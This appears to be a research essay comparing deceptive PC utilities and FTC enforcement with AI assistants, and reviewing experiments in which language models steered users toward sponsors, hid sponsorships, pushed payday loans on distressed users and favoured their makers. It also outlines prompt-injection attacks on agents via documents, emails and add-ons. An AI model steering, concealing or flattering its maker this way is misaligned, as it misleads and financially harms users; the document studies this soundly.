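| Avast | 2014 | Oct 2019 | Feb 2024 | 9 to 10 years | 4 years 4 months | $16.5 million |
| Office Depot and Support.com | 2009 | Nov 2016 | Mar 2019 | 9 to 10 years | 2 years 4 months | $35 million |
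| Restoro and Reimage | Oct 2018 | Unclear | Mar 2024 | At least 5 years 5 months | Unclear | $26 million |

Outsiders, including a repairman, security researchers, journalists and a local television station, exposed Sony BMG, Lenovo, Avast and Office Depot. All four companies had stopped the practices before the FTC announced its settlements, so publicity ended the harm and the orders dealt with refunds and future conduct. Innovative Marketing had no comparable reputation to protect. The FTC needed a court order to stop it, and the defendants defied that order, according to The Register.

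The time before exposure varied much more. Outsiders took ten months or less to expose Sony BMG and Lenovo, but at least five years to expose Avast and about seven to expose Office Depot. Sony BMG and Lenovo put unusual software on customers' machines, where a curious owner could find it. Jumpshot's sales took place away from customers' machines, and Office Depot's customers saw a plausible diagnosis that few had reason to test. Four cases can't establish a general rule, and the table leaves out practices that nobody has discovered.

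American copyright law could also discourage outsiders from investigating software and reporting what they found. It prohibited people from bypassing copy protection, even when that protection endangered the computer. Mulligan and Perzanowski write that other researchers had found problems with Sony BMG's discs before Russinovich but had not made the rootkit public because of this legal risk. Mulligan and Perzanowski proposed a permanent exemption for security research.

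### Could penalties of this size deter anyone?

A seller who cares only about money will compare the profit from deception with the expected penalty. If G is the extra profit, p the chance of having to pay, F the amount the seller would actually pay, r the yearly return on money and t the delay in years, then deception pays when

G > p × F / (1 + r)^t

The division accounts for the delay, because a seller can invest the profits until the penalty falls due.

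Suppose, for illustration, that deception earns $10 million, that one seller in five eventually has to pay, that the case takes four years and that money earns 10% a year. If the regulator takes back the whole $10 million, the seller's expected cost in today's money is about $1.4 million, which leaves an expected gain of about $8.6 million. To remove the incentive, the penalty would have to be about $73 million, more than seven times the profit.

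The FTC rarely had the power to demand a multiple of the profit. It usually can't impose fines for a first violation of the general ban on deception, so its settlements mostly recovered what it called "ill-gotten gains". Taking back only the gains can't deter a seller who expects to escape even occasionally. The chance of being caught may also be lower than one in five. AppEsteem identified almost 300 Deceptors in a single year, many times the number of cases described here from two decades, although the FTC also brought others.

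If Leibowitz's estimate was right, DirectRevenue's owners had made at least $21.5 million and paid $1.5 million. On those figures, even a company certain to face the FTC would have kept about 93% of the money.

Well-known companies faced costs beyond penalties. Sony BMG's recall and later settlements came to about $12.3 million, not counting refunds to buyers or lost sales. According to the California complaint, 12.6 million protected discs were made in 2005, so these costs were almost a dollar a disc. Mulligan and Perzanowski treat the company as "a presumably rational actor" that gave too little weight to security. If we assume Sony BMG expected a one-in-four chance of exposure, copy protection would have needed to earn only about 24 cents a disc to seem worthwhile.

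Avast's $16.5 million payment comes to $2.75 million for each of Jumpshot's six years. If Jumpshot's average yearly profit was higher, Avast still made money after the payment, although it also lost the business and some of its users' trust.

The comparison leaves out bans and shutdowns, which may have mattered more to the fraudulent sellers. Ross's order barred her from selling computer security software, and D'Souza's barred him from any involvement with software that interferes with consumers' computers. Losing a profitable business can cost its owners more than any refund. But the risk of being shut down didn't keep others away. The criminal firm AV3 was already selling fake antivirus when the court stopped Innovative Marketing in December 2008, and it continued for at least another 20 months. AV2's records begin in January 2009. Both firms must have expected either to escape American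 courts or to earn enough before a court reached them.

### Did the orders set rules that others followed?

On a more favourable view, the FTC's early cases mattered more for the rules they set than for the money. The Zango order required the company to get express consent, label its adverts, provide a working uninstaller and supervise its distributors. The DirectRevenue order had similar terms, as did the Sony BMG order where they applied. Google later required that users be able to decline bundled programs, and in 2018 AppEsteem began holding sellers responsible for their partners. Sony BMG's lawyer promised in November 2005 that the company would test and disclose any future copy protection.

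It is hard to tell how much of this the FTC caused. Google and AppEsteem had their own reasons to act, and Sony BMG made its promise more than a year before the FTC settlement. A consent order binds only the company that signs it. Lenovo began shipping VisualDiscovery more than seven years after the FTC said, in the Sony BMG case, that consumers' computers belong to them. But if a company cancelled a similar product after its lawyers read the orders, the public wouldn't know, so we can't tell how often the rules worked.

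The rules probably influenced the form of unwanted software somewhat. In the mid-2000s, Zango's distributors sometimes installed its adware with no prompt at all. By 2015, the large pay-per-install networks at least got users to click a button such as "Express Install" first. Mulligan and Perzanowski had warned in 2007 that licence agreements gave people little real control. They wanted the FTC to set standards for installing software and collecting data, based on research into how people respond to security notices.

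## How closely do AI assistants resemble these utilities?

The sellers in these cases ranged from criminal gangs to a national retail chain, but deception paid them for much the same reasons. Five conditions recur, and an AI assistant can meet any of them:

1. The user couldn't check the diagnosis, even after paying.
2. Whoever made the diagnosis also sold the cure. Office Depot and Support.com both earned more when PC Health Check reported malware.
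3. The software had enough access to create or hide evidence. Some fake antivirus programs locked the computer until its owner paid, and Sony BMG's rootkit hid its own files.
4. Distributors earned money for each sale or installation, so they had no reason to tone down a warning.
5. Penalties came late or were small. Office Depot settled with the FTC nine or ten years after its stores began using the program.

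Access made false diagnoses more convincing and harder to disprove, but a seller could manage without it. Innovative Marketing's "scan" was only a web page, so the company sold false diagnoses to people whose computers it had never examined. The second condition mattered more, because a seller earns nothing by inventing an infection unless somebody pays to remove it. Adware makers and sellers of browsing data are a partial exception, because they diagnosed nothing and earned their money from third parties who wanted to reach or study the user.

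### What the assistants can reach

A chatbot on a website can access what the user types or uploads, and any accounts the user connects. An agent built into Windows can do more, though less than an antivirus program. The agents in Microsoft's preview could work in six of the user's folders, and according to Windows Latest (2025), the design should keep them out of system directories and the places where Windows stores passwords. Only an administrator could turn the feature on, but this enabled it for everyone who used the computer.

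Microsoft warned users that an agent may produce wrong or unexpected results, and that instructions hidden in a document could lead it to send out private data or install malware. One of Microsoft's principles requires agents to produce logs that Windows can check for tampering. These logs would make it harder for an outside company to hide what its agent did, but they offer less protection against Microsoft, which makes both Windows and the Copilot agent.

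AI browsers can reach whatever the user has logged in to. Second Thoughts cites a warning that hidden instructions could send Perplexity's Comet browser to the user's banking site or make it extract saved passwords. In a demonstration, researchers used emails, shared documents and calendar invitations to take over assistants based on Google's Gemini model, and turned on a victim's heating. These attacks come from outsiders, but they rely on access the assistant already has, which its maker could also use.

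OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, has the widest access. People install it on their own computers, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as most useful with complete access to a person's digital life, including email, calendar, programs and chat apps. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted there, said far too many people install it without isolating it from the rest of the computer.

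Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by breaking into their systems, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. Anyone who took over an exposed agent could read months of private messages, and could filter out messages or change the agent's replies before the owner saw them. Fake antivirus software could show a false warning, but an agent that handles someone's email could also hide the bank's message about the resulting payment. OpenClaw's developers would struggle to conceal a feature like this in public code. People who write "skills", the add-ons that connect OpenClaw to other software, might find it easier, and O'Reilly showed how simple it was to attack users through the public skill collection.

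### Who pays for the answers

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in the free version of ChatGPT and in ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that adverts would not influence answers, that it would label them and keep them separate, and that it would never sell users' data to advertisers. It also planned to keep adverts away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. When the test began in February, free users could opt out of adverts in exchange for fewer messages a day.

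ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced in August that adverts were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported in October that more than 100,000 advertisers used the platform, up from 20,000 in late August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the yearly rate rose from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday on November 30. InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, cautioned that the higher figure was extrapolated from a single peak day.

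Even so, adverts are a small part of OpenAI's income. Its total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so adverts contributed 4% to 6%. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so at the pre-holiday rate adverts earned less than $2 a year per user. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month in January, according to PPC Land, or $240 a year. OpenAI would therefore lose as much from one cancelled subscription as it earns from adverts shown to about 120 average users. The average includes subscribers who see no adverts, so a free user is worth somewhat more, but OpenAI still has a strong financial reason not to annoy paying users.

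The way OpenAI sells adverts partly resembles the old affiliate schemes. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning adverts. *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (AdNews, 2026) reported that advertisers could now aim for clicks likely to lead to a sale. Advertisers still pay per click, so OpenAI doesn't receive a share of each purchase, but they will presumably pay more for clicks that produce more sales.

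Under a flat subscription fee, each answer adds to the provider's computing bill but not to its revenue, so the provider may save money by doing too little, whereas usage fees reward doing too much. In November OpenAI fixed an error that had made it undercharge for its newest models, and it told subscribers that their allowance for GPT-6.2 Astra would run out 40% faster. InternetUA expects heavy users to buy extra usage or a more expensive plan as a result. Correcting an undercharge isn't cheating, but few users could tell how much computing their task had needed, which makes an AI model's work a credence good even when the result is correct.

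A commission on purchases would come closest to what the affiliates earned. In its August announcement, OpenAI listed adverts, subscriptions, business customers and usage fees as its sources of income, but didn't mention commissions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, expect merchants to offer tools that let assistants compare and buy products. They point out that an assistant may name only one or two products, so first place is worth more than in a long list of search results.

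Not every company shows adverts. Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, reported in January that Google had no current plans for them in its Gemini app, though that didn't rule them out later. Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT* notes that Anthropic's assistant, Claude, stayed free of adverts.

### Four kinds of assistant compared

The table applies the five conditions to typical products. Some fit more than one column. ChatGPT, for example, is a subscription chatbot for some users and an advertising-funded one for others.

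| Condition | Subscription chatbot | Advertising-funded chatbot | Agent built into an operating system or browser | Self-installed agent such as OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User can't check the advice | Partly: code either runs or fails, but medical or financial advice is hard to judge | Mostly: the user also can't see whether advertisers influenced the answer | Partly: the user can see that a file has moved, but not whether a repair was necessary | Partly: experts can read the agent's code, but not the reasons for a model's advice |
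| Adviser sells the cure | Weakly: the provider sells larger plans and extra usage | Partly: the provider earns money when users click on other companies' products | Strongly, if the maker also sells storage, software or devices | Weakly: the agent is free, but the model's provider may charge by use |
| Access to create or hide evidence | Weakly: it reaches only what the user shares | Weakly: the same, though the advert system also reads the conversation | Partly: it reaches files or logged-in accounts, within limits the maker sets | Strongly: it can reach everything and filter what the owner sees |
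| Distributors paid per sale | Weakly: most users come directly to the provider | Partly: advertisers pay per click and can aim for sales | Weakly so far: the agent arrives with the system, but shopping commissions would change this | Weakly for the agent, but authors of add-ons could earn commissions |
| Late or small penalties | Partly: regulators are slow, but users can cancel | Mostly: regulators are slow, and bias leaves little trace | Partly: the maker is easy to sue, but leaving Windows is difficult | Strongly: the author of an add-on may be anonymous or abroad |

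No assistant in the table matches a registry cleaner on every row. The advertising-funded chatbot takes outside money but has little access to the user's computer, while OpenClaw has that access but little to sell. The built-in agent could most easily combine access with a financial motive. If the owner of a slow laptop asks it for help, it could recommend its maker's cloud storage for the full disk and omit the free tools in Windows without saying anything false.

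The first condition may be spreading as people change what they ask for. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing that advice has overtaken writing among consumers' requests to ChatGPT. People can read a draft letter and decide whether they like it, but they often ask for advice because they can't judge the matter themselves. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, adds that users can't check whether a company has tuned its model's answers to favour a product, because they can't see how the company trained it.

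### What a language model changes

The Seattle television station KIRO needed only six new computers to expose Office Depot's program, because ticking a box in the program always produced the same diagnosis. A language model writes each answer afresh, so its bias may show only in how often it gives certain answers. Suppose an assistant recommends its maker's storage plan in 12 of 100 conversations, but would do so in eight if the maker gained nothing from the sale. A tester who could compare the two versions would need almost 900 conversations with each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a customer could not detect it from a single conversation.

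Deceiving customers is also harder with an assistant, because it writes a new answer each time. Restoro's programmers could write one false message and rely on every customer seeing it, but a company that tells a model to exaggerate can't be sure that it will, or that it will keep exaggerating when a customer asks whether a free tool would do the job.

A model can also respond to a customer's doubts. PC Health Check could not tell a customer which file was infected, while a model could supply a plausible file name and explanation. Restoro used human telemarketers for this, and they dealt with people who had already bought something. A model could have the same conversation with every free user for the cost of the computing. OpenAI said in January that users might soon be able to question an advert before buying, which would make the advert an interactive sales pitch, though it would be labelled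 as an advert.

An AI assistant may become biased without any dishonesty by its seller. A model could favour its maker's products because its training text praised them, or because the people who rated its answers liked them. The FTC could use Kristy Ross's chat logs as evidence, but a company with an accidentally biased model would have no such messages. The company could still measure the bias and retrain the model, but it would have little reason to look if the bias earned it money.

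An assistant can also make a credence good easier to judge. The hotel employee who checked a fake antivirus program by running it again could today describe the warning to a chatbot, which would probably recognize the trick. A second opinion from a company that sells no repairs separates the diagnosis from the sale, and it costs almost nothing, whereas a second garage charges for its time. Liu and colleagues suggest that assistants could also show people how shops and social networks have classified them, and help them correct those classifications. These benefits depend on the second assistant being independent, and two products built on the same model may share the same bias.

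Large providers also want repeat business. The fake antivirus firms could escape complaints by renaming their products, but OpenAI and Microsoft couldn't. Microsoft appears to respond to concerns about its agents. In the first version of its Windows preview, turning the feature on gave agents access to the six folders. After critical press coverage, later versions asked for consent first. Windows Latest (2025) noted that Microsoft's earlier documentation had been unclear.

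But a reputation protects users only from conduct they can discover. Lenovo and Avast had reputations too, and both stopped only after outsiders exposed them. Financial pressure can also make a company favor short-term gains. OpenAI wrote in January that it put users' trust ahead of revenue. In December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of gaining users. Its revenue hadn't grown for two months and was nearly 20% below internal projections for the quarter. The new focus doesn't break OpenAI's promise, since a company can raise revenue honestly, but it does test whether OpenAI will keep it.

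### Does the comparison assume its answer?

Someone who compares AI assistants with known cases of deceptive utilities is likely to find cause for alarm. The cases come mostly from lawsuits, and the FTC sues companies over deception, so honest companies are left out. If 1,000 software makers met all five conditions and 50 of them deceived their customers, every lawsuit would involve one of the 50. A person who read only the lawsuits would conclude that the conditions always lead to deception. Nobody has counted the honest makers, so the proportion that deceive their customers is unknown.

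Utilities that had just as much access but mostly behaved well make a fairer test. A password manager stores the passwords to its user's bank, email and work accounts, which is more than any registry cleaner could reach. None of the FTC cases described above involved a password manager. The maker usually sells a subscription, and the user can see every day whether the program fills in the right password. Some password managers also warn about weak or reused passwords, but the user can check these warnings and change the passwords for free. Password managers therefore fully meet the third condition but barely meet the first two.

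The antivirus program built into Windows is a harder case, because its users can't tell whether a reported infection is real. It also has deep access, but it removes what it finds at no charge, so Microsoft gains nothing by inventing an infection. People complain more when Microsoft has something to sell, as the gHacks readers did about its prompts to upgrade Windows.

Both examples suggest that money matters more than access, but they don't prove it. The makers of these products also have reputations to protect, which could explain their good behaviour equally well. Avast helps to separate the two explanations, because it had a well-known name and still sold its users' browsing data.

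Kerschbamer and colleagues visited working computer repair shops, not defendants in lawsuits, so their results give some idea of how often repairers give in to the temptation to cheat. Some shops did cheat, but when the customer suggested no cause for the fault, fewer than half charged more than the usual diagnosis fee. Some asked for very little, though they could easily have inflated the job.

Given this objection, the history can't show what share of AI assistants will deceive their users, but it can still suggest which assistants are most likely to do so, and how.

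### Predictions that evidence could contradict

If the five conditions explain the old deceptions and also apply to AI assistants, the predictions below should come true by the end of 2028. Each is listed with the evidence that would count against it.

- Income will predict bias better than access does. Assistants that earn money from advertisers or merchants will favour paying companies more often than subscription assistants do. The prediction fails if repeated tests find no difference, or find more bias in agents that have full access but sell nothing.
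- Large providers will mislead mostly by leaving things out, such as a free alternative to their own product. Several independent findings that a large provider's assistant routinely invents faults would contradict this.
- Invented problems will come mainly from small companies that build on someone else's model, and from authors of add-ons. It would count against this if most proven cases involved the companies that train the models.
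- At least one large advertising-funded assistant will let payments affect the answer itself, and not only a labelled box beside it. If all of them still keep the two apart, the pressure from advertisers was weaker than the history suggests.
- Outsiders will expose the first serious case at a large provider, the provider will end the practice within months, and a regulator will take at least another year to reach a settlement. A regulator that discovers the case itself, or settles it sooner, would show that enforcement has improved.
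- People who can consult an independent assistant will pay for fewer false scans than people who can't. An experiment in which both groups paid equally often would mean that the main advantage of AI assistants over the old utilities doesn't protect buyers in practice.

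## Do AI models recommend what pays their operator?

The prediction that income affects advice is the easiest to test in a laboratory, because a researcher can act as the operator. The researcher writes a system prompt that mentions a sponsor, asks for advice as an ordinary user would, and counts how often the model recommends the sponsor's product. These experiments can show how a model responds to such a prompt, but not how many real operators write one.

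### A flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 language models the job of booking assistant on a flight website. In the system prompt, they told the model that the site had sponsorship agreements with certain airlines and suggested, without insisting, that it favour their flights. A user then asked for help with a trip. The model could offer two flights with similar schedules, one from a sponsor at $1,200 to $1,500 and one from another airline at $500 to $700. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and reasoning setting, which determined whether the model worked through the problem before answering.

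Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The table shows five of the models, and its other columns come from follow-up experiments described below. Ranges cover different users and reasoning settings. The columns on hidden prices and sponsorship count only conversations in which the model mentioned the sponsor's flight.

| Model | Recommended dearer flight | Interrupted a chosen purchase | Hid the price | Hid the sponsorship | Promoted payday loans |
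|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 0% | 35–38% | 60% or more |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 0–49% | 61–76% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 0–9% | 81–99% | 60% or more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 0% | 65–74% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 0% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

Most models treated richer and poorer users differently. Details in each request suggested the user's occupation and income. On average, the models recommended the sponsor's flight to 64.1% of apparently richer users and 48.6% of poorer ones. Gemini 3 Pro never recommended it to poorer users, so its average of 37% comes entirely from richer ones. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it to 80% of poorer users. Reasoning before answering widened the gap, mainly because the rate for richer users rose by 17.5 percentage points.

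Some of this difference could be reasonable advice, since a rich traveller may care less about an extra $700, but that doesn't explain recommending a flight the user can't afford. In one version of the test, the user had enough money for only the cheaper flight, and the models still recommended the more expensive one in 21.4% of trials. In another, the user couldn't afford either flight, and the models recommended the more expensive one in 31.5% of trials on average. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended it to these poorer users 93.3% of the time.

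### Does a bigger commission make a difference?

To separate the user's interest from the company's, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price. They then fitted each model's choices to a formula for the probability of recommending the sponsor:

P = σ(α + β × (c₂ − c₁) / w + γ × r × c₁)

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsor's flight, c₂ the price of the other flight, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. σ turns any number into a probability. α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is its sensitivity to the user's extra cost as a share of wealth, and γ is its sensitivity to the commission.

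If the flights cost $1,300 and $600, the extra $700 is 1.75 times the wealth of a user with $400, but 0.35% of the wealth of a user with $200,000. The commission on the more expensive flight ranges from $13 to $260.

Most models readily recommended the sponsor and adjusted to the user's wealth, but they responded inconsistently to the commission. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by five points or less.

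Unlike a fake antivirus affiliate, a model doesn't earn commissions, so they can influence its recommendations only through the operator's instructions or training. A regulator looking for the effect of a high commission would therefore learn more from reading the operator's prompts than from comparing commission rates.

### What the models left out

In a second experiment, the user asked the assistant to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsor's flight in more than 80% of these conversations, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The rate for Claude 4.5 Opus is uncertain, because Wu and colleagues give 28% to 50% in their text but 56% to 90% in their table.

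The researchers found that no model made false statements about prices, journey times or stopovers, but some slanted the comparison. Since the sponsors were chosen at random, an honest assistant would present the sponsor's flight as better at most half the time, and less often if it considered the price. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 95% of the conversations in which it mentioned the sponsor's flight, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

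On average, models hid the sponsorship 65% of the time and the price 21% of the time, and older or weaker models such as GPT-3.5 accounted for much of the price figure. Claude 4.5 Opus pushed the sponsor's flight less than the other models did, but when it mentioned that flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. These results fit the prediction that large providers' assistants will mislead mostly by leaving things out. A user can check a price before paying but is unlikely to ask about an undisclosed sponsorship.

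The researchers also asked the models to solve maths problems while the system prompt encouraged them to promote paid study services. Every model tried to solve the problem, so none withheld the answer to make the user pay for help, as a registry cleaner would. Some models also advertised a sponsored service the user didn't need. Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned one in 25% of its answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39%, Grok 4.1 Fast in 47% and GPT-5.1 in none.

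The most worrying results came from a test in which a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice and the system prompt named payday lenders as sponsors. Payday loans are short-term and expensive, and they can trap borrowers in debt. Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders in at least 60% of trials, and the tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so in 1% or less. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100% when they did little or no reasoning.

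### Are the models only following instructions?

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, argues that the experiment shows only that "LLMs follow instructions", which it says is good for safety. It also points out that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that the test isn't evidence that ChatGPT or its competitors are steering real users.

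Wu and colleagues anticipated the point about instructions. Their prompt encouraged the models to favour sponsors but didn't require it, so a model that recommended the cheaper flight wasn't disobeying. The researchers therefore treat the results as a measure of each model's default behaviour. It would also be hard to explain by obedience alone why Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive flight three times as often as Claude 4.5 Opus.

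The models' behavior in the loan test is harder to explain as obedience. Their instructions were to promote the lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit", and an expensive loan rarely benefits someone who is already in financial trouble. In another test, the system prompt contained an instruction to act only in the customer's interest. Most models recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini went against that instruction, often recommending the sponsor in more than 90% of trials.

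Firmer instructions may remove the differences between models. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, told five models to persuade people to choose sponsored books, and found no significant differences in their success. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, the most restrained of the five flight assistants in the table. Its restraint may protect users only when an operator hints rather than gives a direct order, at least when the product is harmless.

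The objection is strongest for the flights, because shops promote their partners all the time and an operator can reasonably expect its assistant to do the same. But following instructions doesn't make a sales method honest. Office Depot's employees were following instructions when they ticked the boxes in PC Health Check. The technician who told a customer to ignore the program's result was working against the sale. A dishonest operator needs an assistant that will go along with it, and these experiments suggest that many models would.

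### Do people take the advice?

Salvi and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can steer people toward sponsored products. They randomly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose one book to receive. When people used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. When a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a statistically significant increase. The share rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

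Warning people and labelling the books as sponsored lowered this only to 55.5%, a change that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intentions, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and very few could tell which books it had promoted. These results support keeping adverts out of the answer itself, as OpenAI has promised to do, since position alone had little effect. They give less support to relying on labels once a model is promoting products.

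It's less clear that the readers were worse off. When offered a dollar in place of the book, people in all groups kept their choice at similar rates. After learning about the sponsorship, about five percentage points fewer kept it in the groups that had faced persuasion. But a free e-book is a low-stakes choice that people can judge by reading, while a computer repair has higher stakes and is harder to judge.

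In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) tried to measure the effect of commissions using simulated travellers, but the evidence is weak. A small model wrote sales messages for a travel agency, and two other models acted as the travellers. With one of these models, sales messages produced 7.69 more acceptances per 100 travellers than plain descriptions did. With the other, the increase was 3.50 and became statistically significant only when Liu added more cases. The main test used only travellers who were already close to accepting, which makes a change of mind more likely. It also compared a sales message with a bare template, so any lively description might have had some effect, even without a commission.

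### Repeating the experiment

Maier and colleagues repeated Wu's experiments on ten open models, which anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Their first attempt, based only on the published description, gave badly wrong results. In both studies another language model, called the judge, read the replies and classified them. Three details of this process caused the errors:

- The judge had a limit of 64 tokens, or short pieces of text. A judge that reasoned first used them all up before reaching a verdict, and the program recorded its verdict as "unclear". The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% instead of roughly 65%.
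- Some models put their answer in a part of the output meant for reasoning. The program saved an empty reply and never sent it to the judge.
- The judge could read the model's private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. It treated this as disclosure to the user, so models appeared to hide the sponsorship only 3% of the time, instead of about 96%.

Someone who made only the first mistake would have concluded that models mostly ignore sponsors, while making only the last would have led them to praise the models for their openness.

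After these corrections, the ten open models recommended the more expensive flight in 46.9% of trials, with rates ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to richer users. The two OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

The loan figures come from a keyword search that also counted replies warning against payday loans. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies by hand and put this error below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to support that estimate, since an error rate of almost 10% could go unnoticed. Even at that rate, the open models would have promoted the loans in more than 85% of trials.

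The choice of judge also affected the flight results. Three judges read the same 1,000 replies from the open models and found sponsored recommendations in 47%, 65% and 71% of them. They disagreed even more about hidden sponsorship, which two judges found in about a third of the replies and the other found in only 5%. We can be fairly confident that many models favour sponsors when an operator suggests it, but much less confident about the exact percentages, especially for hidden sponsorship.

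### A request that almost removed the bias

To test what users could do for themselves, Maier and colleagues also added one of four short requests to the user's message, leaving the operator's prompt unchanged. The percentages show how often the models still recommended the sponsor's flight.

| Request added by the user | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
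| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The table of flights may matter less than the study's title suggests. The most successful request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the open models that instruction worked almost as well without a table. In the original experiment the user never said that price mattered most, so the model could choose on other grounds. When the user set a clear rule, the operator's suggestion had little effect.

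The user's request for a table also worked better than an instruction from the operator. When the system prompt told GPT-4o to act only for the customer, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%, whereas the user's request reduced it to zero. But the user has to know to ask for a table and has to want something that is easy to rank, such as a low price.

Maier and colleagues tried these requests only on the flights. They argue that such requests would not help with payday loans, because a person in financial distress is in no position to compare offers and is harmed by following the recommendation. Buyers of a credence good also often need to know whether to buy at all, which a comparison of sellers doesn't show. A neutral table of payday lenders could show which one charges least, but not that the borrower should avoid them all. A fair comparison of three registry cleaners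 could likewise identify the cheapest without revealing that the computer doesn't need one.

### Favouring the maker without being asked

In all the experiments above, someone told the model about a sponsor. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models favour the company that made them when nobody asks them to. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models from those companies about them, using 25 different questions. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they could not choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

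Some stories are more damaging than others, and some models are kinder to every company. The researchers therefore compared how a company's models treated stories about that company with how they treated stories about other companies, then adjusted for how other companies' models treated the same stories. For example, if a company's models score 0.6 on stories about it and 0.5 on the rest, while other companies' models score 0.5 on both, the company's partiality is 0.1. A value of 1 would mean that its models always defended it completely and always condemned its competitors.

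| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effects are small. On the judges' five-point scale, the effect is roughly 0.6 points for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. Nobody would notice a difference as small as OpenAI's in a single conversation. Finke and Casper argue that the scale makes the bias look smaller than it is, since no usable model could come close to a value of 1.

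They can't tell where the bias comes from. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for example by including its employees' writing in the training data. A model might also have developed the tendency by itself. Anthropic asks its Claude models, in published guidance, not to favor the company's interests when helping users, but also to be cautious about actions that could harm its reputation. These two aims can conflict when a user asks about a scandal involving the company.

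For each of the four companies whose models showed a clear bias, the newest and most capable model tested was the least biased. This could reflect progress, coincidence or evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it may be in a test. At least 23 answers from two Claude models included a suspicion of this kind, typically that the user had invented a story to see whether the model would believe it. Such suspicion might make a model behave better than usual, but it might also make the model dismiss true stories about its maker.

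Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a similar bias with a different method. They asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent favoured the GPT-4o label on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's.

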